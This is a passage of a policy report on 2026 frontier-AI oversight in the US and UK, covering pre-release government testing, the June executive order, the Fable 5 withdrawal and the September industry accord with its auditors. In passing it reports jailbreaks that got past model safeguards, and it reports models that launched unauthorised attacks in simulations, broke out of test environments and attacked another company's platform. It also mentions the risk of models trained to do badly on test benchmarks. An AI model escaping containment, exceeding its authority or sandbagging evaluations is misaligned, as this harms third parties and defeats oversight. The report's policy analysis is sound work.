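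Testing periods had already shrunk by then. In April 2025 City AM, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied that automated tests and checks on nearly final models kept safety a priority. Automation saves time, but less on slow expert work like that which turned two apparently useless flaws in ChatGPT Agent into a working attack.

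AISI had only partial access to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. In six hours, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The newsletter argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe, and that such tests achieve little if nobody has to act on the results.

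The second complaint is somewhat too strong, since OpenAI did act on what AISI found. The first is harder to answer. Each fix produces a version that the testers have not seen, so a developer that wants real assurance has to leave time for a second round of testing. OpenAI could have delayed the launch to allow this, but no agreement or law required it to.

AISI got no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. UK officials quoted by the Financial Times saw signs of a "wider protectionist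 shift" among American technology companies.

A partial explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American policy on computer security. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that the policy existed "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

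The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had routinely tested models before release, however, and the two countries had agreed in 2024 to test them jointly. The official's claim is consistent with this record if American testers went first. Anthropic seems to have followed the request with Mythos 5.1. It declined to comment on Politico's report, but it said when it launched the model that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government replied that no country could tackle these risks alone and that it would keep working with the United States.

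The American reason has some merit for a model that is good at hacking, because whoever gets it first can find and fix weaknesses before others find them. But the request would leave AISI less time to test. If a developer sets aside two weeks for outside tests and CAISI uses the first ten days, AISI has four left. The request did not end British access, since AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI may or may not have waited for the American tests to finish first.

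### Cooperation and independence

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies share more with a partner than with an inspector. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports this up to a point, because OpenAI let the testers attack the product and also helped them understand how it worked. Companies have also provided models with the safeguards removed, even though such models would be dangerous if they leaked. The agreements were also made quickly, with CAISI announcing its new ones within weeks of the alarm over Mythos.

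This evidence comes largely from the institutes and from OpenAI, all of which have reason to present the arrangement as a success. It also can't be compared with results from compulsory testing, because neither institute has tested American models under compulsion. In the nuclear case, inspectors with a right of entry still had informal conversations with plant owners, which suggests that compulsion and cooperation can coexist. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as two weeks with the final version of a model, and leave the rest to cooperation. Companies would have a reason to withhold extra help only if they expected the testers to use it against them. Some might, but they can already withhold whatever they like under the present arrangement.

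AISI has criticised models from companies whose goodwill it depends on, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim that such dependence keeps testers from being critical. OpenAI's system card described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authority. Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, AISI published its finding that the same model launched unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier models. Both statements may be accurate, because the tests differed, but a timid institute would hardly have published the second. Six weeks afterwards, OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra before release. In October, AISI also wrote about Mythos 5's misconduct. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish criticism, since it had kept that model from everyone outside the United States.

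A list of publications shows only the published criticism, however, and outsiders don't know what an institute left out or toned down. Some published findings are also acceptable to the developer. A report that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking is alarming, but it also advertises the model's ability and supports the company's own risk rating. AISI's independence would face a harder test if it had to announce, a week before a launch, that the safeguards were inadequate and the company should wait.

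AISI does not usually pass that sort of judgement. Its 2025 survey of frontier models found that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the survey as evidence for decision-makers and says it was not meant to recommend policy. This restraint may come from AISI's scientific role more than from fear of losing access. De Zoete's response to the loss of Mythos 5.1 looks more like dependence. An inspector turned away from a power station would have reported a violation, but De Zoete had none to report and wrote instead of "trusted relationships" and daily conversations with companies.

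The institutes and the companies also hire from the same small group of experts. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American institute under President Biden, has since joined Anthropic, and AISI recruited some of its first leaders from DeepMind. A government can hardly test frontier models without people who have worked on them. But staff who may later want a job at a developer have a reason to judge it leniently, and they would still have it if the institutes had a legal right of access.

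The public evidence suggests that dependence on developers' goodwill has limited what AISI sees, and when, more than it has softened what AISI reports. CAISI is harder to judge because it publishes little about the American models it tests. The most useful legal powers would therefore concern access: a minimum testing period, a look at the final safeguards, and public notice when a developer withholds a model from testing. None of these powers would require a government to decide which models are safe enough to sell.

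Even so, a British law would have done little about Mythos 5.1. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. If Parliament required an American developer to hand over a model that the US government had asked it to hold back, the developer would probably comply with the US request and launch late in Britain, or not at all.

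## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

In September the White House requested American tests before British ones, but did not order them. The administration's main written policy on testing before release is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary process and ruled out using that process to license models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power against two Anthropic models, and by the end of June OpenAI was clearing its customers with the government.

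### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give only selected partners access to its new model, Mythos, so that they could strengthen their defences before others got it. By June Mythos had found 23,019 security issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). A criminal gang with the same tool could have found many of these flaws first.

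Around the end of April, the White House informally asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to the model. Officials feared that malicious users would gain access to its hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for when to do so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

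An executive order could turn this improvisation into a procedure, but administration officials disagreed about how far to go. In late May, the administration invited top AI executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order Trump signed in June was nearly identical to the shelved draft. Officials had considered a 90-day review period before cutting it to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. A&O Shearman, a law firm, reads the final text as a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation.

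Developers care a great deal about the length of the review window because a 90-day review could use up a leading developer's whole advantage over its American rivals. A 30-day window would still give testers far longer than the roughly four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the order contains

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the full text. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

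1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
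4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The definition depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers. The order also sets no consequence for a bad test result and no procedure for a developer that withdraws. It gives an intelligence agency the leading role in checking models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and its separate testing agreements, is only consulted.

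Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority they already have under other laws, so an agency that can restrict exports, for example, keeps that power. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the clause even if it believed it was effectively being licensed.

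### The 30 days

The order applies only to covered models whose developers choose to take part, and it mentions a period of up to 30 days. That period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many accounts instead describe the order as a 30-day wait before release. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, wrote that it asked companies to submit advanced models 30 days before release. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) went further and called the period an enforced pause.

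Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 1 September, or it could begin on 25 September and last six days. The developer does not have to postpone either release, whatever the testers find. The public could wait longer than 30 days after the model is finished, but the extra month in this example comes from the developer's plan to serve partners first.

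The Blaze, relying on leaks to Axios about the later framework, also wrote that company employees could make only limited use of a model during the review. The order contains no such limit. If the framework does, it would restrict internal deployment, which hardly any American rule does, and developers would be conceding much more than a short launch delay.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and before the agencies had built anything under it. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive work. American and British government testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

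Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. After learning of their report, the government used export-control powers on 12 June to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

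The two sides disagreed about whether the problem justified such a step. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. A senior government official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If accurate, Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the tests do not address how the company behaved when officials raised the matter, and the public has only each side's word on that.

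They also had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed scoring each one on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first.

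Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

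Lutnick attached conditions that Anthropic had agreed to meet: looking for security risks and dealing with them, reporting malicious activity, and cooperating with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to DW, he warned that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for them to use. It described the industry standard it was working towards as voluntary, but Anthropic itself now faced a possible penalty for not cooperating, which the June order did not provide.

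Anthropic had not needed anyone's approval to launch Fable, so the episode resembled a product recall more than a licensing decision. It also showed that taking part in testing did not protect a company from later government action. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks, but officials still had it withdrawn three days after release.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next launch came closer to licensing. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had been showing the model to officials for a month. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. The request came from the White House, and no agency issued an order. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*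 attributed the decision to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

OpenAI said the model fell short of the Critical level for hacking in its own safety framework. But a source told Gold that both the company and the administration considered it "on par" with Mythos. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The company complied because it thought this was the fastest way to a broad release. According to Automated Home, the broad release came on 9 July, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

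Hashim noted that the delay was partly to give the government time to finish its testing framework. That is a poor reason to hold back a product if the tests found nothing wrong. Companies were also unsure which part of the government was in charge, since Commerce had acted against Anthropic and the White House had approached OpenAI. Brad Carson, who heads a political fundraising group that favours AI safety, told CNN that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

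### A framework for invited readers

An official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went over the final version with a larger group of companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it.

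The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold for covered models is also classified, but the order does not classify the framework. The White House official said the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

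Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers who knew the test questions could train models to do badly on them. As with CAISI's agreements, the terms are less sensitive. They cover how a developer asks for a designation, how officials protect the developer's trade secrets, and who can become a trusted partner.

Without these terms, an outsider cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. If one developer's model got through in five days and another's took 30, the second model might have been more dangerous, or officials might have disfavored its developer. The Cato Institute (2026) said the public would not learn, among other things, the evaluation criteria, which companies were covered or who the trusted partners were. Customers also cannot tell whether a model on sale went through the process, failed part of it or skipped it.

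Smaller developers have the more practical complaint that a company outside the August meetings does not know what it would be agreeing to. Unlike its larger rivals, it therefore can't plan a launch around the review or judge whether its secrets would be safe. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from both left and right was asking for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview.

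Leaked details relayed by The Blaze suggest that the framework exempts open-source models from review entirely. That would be an odd gap in a policy about hacking, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch Fable off within hours.

It is also unclear, according to Axios, whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. If Britain's AISI qualified, it could expect early access under the framework. Otherwise, it would depend on what American officials allowed.

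### How voluntary the process is

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They gave no examples, but several launches on the public record bear on the claim.

| Model | Known government action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, spring 2026 | White House asked Anthropic not to widen access | Anthropic apparently went along with it |
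| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Binding export-control order | Off for everyone from 12 June; Fable back on 1 July, Mythos for some US organisations from late June |
| GPT-5.6, June | White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch | About 20 approved companies, then general release on 9 July |
| Mythos 5.1, September | White House reportedly asked for American testing before AISI got new models | Released to vetted partners, without going to AISI |
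| Fable 5.1, September | None publicly known | General release on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | None publicly known | Phased release from 3 September |

The first three cases support the description. In each, the government objected to how widely a developer was sharing a model that was good at hacking, and the developer gave way. But all three happened before the framework existed, and OpenAI accepted its restrictions as a short-term step toward a "repeatable process", so these cases are weaker evidence of how that process works now.

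The later cases are harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went straight to general release, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also launched that model with a limited group. Starting with partners and releasing to the public later matches the sequence in the June order. But Anthropic had already chosen this approach for Mythos in April, before the order, so it does not show that officials dictated the schedule.

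Some delays had internal causes. Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived* attributed a several-week delay to the July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models attacked another company's platform, after which OpenAI rebuilt some of its safety tools. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI pulled another release at the end of September amid security worries. Officials may have played a part in either decision, since a company can hold a model back at the government's request without telling anyone.

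There are also signs that the White House wanted lighter oversight by the autumn. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order with Trump's praise for corporate "self-policing" in late September. Days earlier, though, an official had defended the policy of putting American tests first.

On balance, "approval required" was a fair description of GPT-5.6 in June, but it has not been shown to be accurate for December. A developer may legally decline to take part, but in June no developer with a model of that kind resisted the government for long. Publishing the framework would help settle whether a routine launch now needs officials' approval.

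### Where the pressure comes from

Export controls are the government's strongest known source of leverage. An order aimed at foreign nationals can close a product to Americans too, as it did with Anthropic's Fable, and can bar some of the company's own researchers from working on the model. The White House approached OpenAI less than two weeks after the Commerce Department issued the Fable order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, whose department controls exports, the day before the request became public. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable order, and nobody has reported that Lutnick threatened the company, though that order would probably have made an explicit threat unnecessary.

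Companies also have reason to participate because they want to stay on good terms with the government. According to Transformer, the main leverage over Anthropic in the spring was the threat of damaging an already poor relationship. Mondaq calls participation close to mandatory because companies that decline risk national security scrutiny and harm to their reputations. Since the autumn, developers have had another reason to avoid a quarrel, because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation that could compel testimony and documents from several AI companies (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). That investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, not refusal to submit a model for testing.

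Procurement could plausibly put pressure on developers to cooperate, but there is less evidence for it. The federal government buys AI systems on a large scale, and the order tells officials to help agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A developer that cooperates may therefore gain customers as well as goodwill. Private buyers could add to the pressure if they came to prefer models the government had reviewed. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* raised the possibility that the order would affect companies' purchasing. But the order does not make participation a condition of any contract, and no official is known to have threatened to cancel one over testing.

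The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over military uses of Claude, not because the company refused a test. Other developers could still learn from the designation that a disagreement with one part of the government can be expensive.

These forms of pressure work best on a large American company that sells a closed model around the world, and have little effect on a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. They also depend on officials choosing to use them, and Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a more predictable process. Anthropic wanted a transparent one, set out in statute, that would let the government block unsafe releases. OpenAI asked only for a repeatable one.

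## The September 2026 White House accord and outside auditors

The June order dealt with government tests of models before release. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement, this time about the companies' own controls and the outside auditors who are to check them.

### What the companies signed

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI, now SpaceX's AI business). Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 pledges, are not among the signatories. The text fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

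1. **Internal controls** monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
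4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers training, so it applies even to models that a company never releases. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the wording on hacking follows a summer in which several signatories' models broke out of their test environments.

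NDTV Profit (2026) noted that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no company promised to publish it. The accord is weaker in that respect than the 2023 pledges, which included public reporting.

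The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law unless it also misleads its customers or investors.

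### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to make its recommendations, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. They are therefore due around 12 February 2027. The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

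The task force's job is to coordinate and advise, although Clayton said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the task force will send its findings to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Under its reported charter, it would examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, which suggests that it cannot demand such reports itself.

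Some members do have powers through their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC, for example, can compel companies to produce documents. Clayton can also simply tell a company what he expects. He said that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, the government immediately told the company to help those affected patch their systems. Companies have reason to obey because the government can hurt them in other ways, as Anthropic learned in June.

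Democrats in Congress were unimpressed. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her criticism is fair, because when a president creates a body by announcement, the next president can abolish it in the same way.

### Which dates are promises

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, task force members met representatives of the six companies, and the White House then published a set of dates. The table uses the verbs from the White House statement, as quoted or reported by CNA (2026).

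| Date | Step | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim" |

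The first four are voluntary commitments, and the board review is only an aim. A company that tries to have its committee meet by February but fails has not broken the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with auditors.

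Even so, the dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The 2023 promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" was too general to check this way.

The auditor's job also changed between the two texts. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls work, but in December the companies agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety".

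### Auditing a company and testing a model

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest guide to this kind of audit. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company does what its safety framework says, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether doing so would be enough to contain the risk. Testing the model shows what it can do, or how easily someone can get round its safeguards, but does not establish compliance or adequacy.

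The September wording calls for a compliance review, because controls are "operating as intended" when they do what the company intended. Suppose a developer requires staff to read its agents' logs once a month. If the auditor finds that they did so every month, the company passes. But an agent that began misbehaving the day after a review could continue for about four weeks before anyone looked. Conversely, a harmless model could pass every test at a company with no working controls.

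*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader role for auditors, who would verify a company's safety claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Several co-authors have a professional interest in the idea because they work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research.

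### From a promise to a checklist

An auditor first needs criteria. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to get them. The simplest is to grade each sentence of the safety framework as written, but many sentences are too vague to grade. The most elaborate is to rate each company process on a maturity scale, from improvised to excellent. A control framework falls between these two, listing the outcomes that must hold and the specific measures meant to secure them.

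In the mock example, the desired outcome is that a model's safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough to use) stays accurate after release. The controls include having two named people monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random selection of the controls and records whether the company has implemented them.

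The accord's promise about hacking could be handled in the same way. Suppose a developer tests its agents in a sealed environment and, as a control, has an engineer confirm before each run that the internet connection is blocked. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence an auditor might use into four tiers, and the auditor would learn something different about this control from each.

| Tier | Typical evidence | What it would show here |
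|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Someone is responsible for the block |
| Procedural | Process documents, approval records | Engineers have a checklist and sign it |
| Operational | Staff interviews, watching the work | Whether they check the connection before signing |
| Technical | System logs, the auditor's own tests | Whether the block was in place and held |

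The lower rows give better evidence but require more access, which carries risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting the auditor's staff, showing sensitive documents only in a supervised room and recording every file the auditor opens.

The number of runs the auditor examines also matters. Suppose the developer makes 10,000 test runs in a quarter, and the auditor checks 60 at random and finds the block in place every time. If 4.9 percent of all runs lacked the block, a sample of 60 would still miss them all about 5 percent of the time. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 490 runs were unprotected, and a single unprotected run may be enough for an agent to reach a stranger's server. To lower that limit to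 one run in 1,000, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 runs. Sampling is a good way to audit expense claims, where one missed error costs little. Software that checks every log would be much better for a control like this one, and Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audits wherever feasible.

### How much an audit can assure

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish light audits from deep ones. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines more of the organisation. The auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important only at level 4.

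In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of existing practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically feasible. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the few audits they placed at level 1. Evaluators have since gained deeper access at some companies, but an auditor hired this December will still have to accept some of what it is told without verifying it.

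The accord doesn't specify an audit level. One signatory could commission a level 2 audit and another a short review of its organisation charts, and both would have kept their word. The public may not notice the difference. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", because people assume an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

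Audits of AI companies also go out of date faster than financial audits. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would review slow-changing areas, such as management, occasionally and in depth, and monitor fast-changing ones automatically. They would also add reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

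### What happens to a bad report

Homewood and colleagues list options for publishing the results, from saying nothing to releasing a detailed report with the company's planned corrections. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants, keeps its findings confidential but lets a plant disclose that a review took place. The most open approach Homewood and colleagues suggest for AI companies is to publish a summary and share fuller results privately with the government and other key parties.

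The accord requires reports only to the board committee, so the Super Intelligence Force would learn of a bad audit only if the company or the auditor chose to tell it. Some companies may keep the findings even more private by hiring a law firm as the reviewer, because attorney-client privilege can protect them in many jurisdictions. Homewood and colleagues count this among the advantages of law firms. Privilege might make employees more candid, since a report showing that managers knew of a danger can later help prove negligence. Several lawsuits are pending against the signatories, so the temptation to use a law firm must be considerable. But privilege would make the audit nearly useless to anyone outside the company.

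The committee must make sure that the company fixes problems, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to stop anything in the meantime. Homewood and colleagues consider three responses to a failed review: carry on as before, delay some activities until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The second seems the most sensible if the company chooses the key areas in advance. For instance, it might decide to halt all hacking tests if an internet block fails, but to halt nothing if an organisation chart is outdated. A company that chooses the key areas after seeing the findings will be tempted to pick those that are easy to fix.

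### Who is qualified, and who pays

Six companies have to find auditors by the end of December, and few firms have the right mix of skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) high on compliance work and handling secrets but low on AI expertise. They rate evaluation organisations such as METR high on AI expertise and medium on handling secrets, but in May 2025 these organisations had limited staff and no experience of compliance reviews. The obvious solution is for an accounting firm to subcontract to an evaluation organisation, although staff at the audited company may then be unsure which of the two is responsible for what.

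The supply of outside AI auditors is growing. Crowell & Moring reports that California has passed laws creating a process for validating them. The American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company have begun to offer a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But in November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed the evaluation and assessment ecosystem among what California needs to strengthen.

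The company also pays the auditor, and auditors want to keep large clients. Homewood and colleagues expect this pressure to be worst at small firms, which might get much of their income from one developer. Famous auditors have more reason to be strict because they have more reputation to lose, but that did not prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which Brundage and colleagues cite as warnings about auditors that depend on a few big clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want researchers to look urgently for other ways to pay auditors.

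Someone would have to enforce such rules. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees that board. He has pointed to the commission's risk-management models as a guide for AI, so he should at least be familiar with the idea.

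A cheaper protection would be to let the independent board committee choose and dismiss the auditor. American law already requires this for the financial audits of listed companies, because managers should not pick the people who check their work. The December dates make this harder, because companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but their board committees need only aim to meet a month later. If a company has no suitable committee yet, its managers will probably choose the auditor.

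The minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check are also late, due a month after the auditors themselves, who arrive by 31 December. The gap does little harm if the auditors spend it getting to know the company, but there is a danger that they will help write the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. A company that needs help with both designing and evaluating its controls should hire two firms. Standards for the audits, such as how much evidence is enough and what counts as independence, have no due date.

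### Whether the accord is a start

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text partly supports that reading, since it says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

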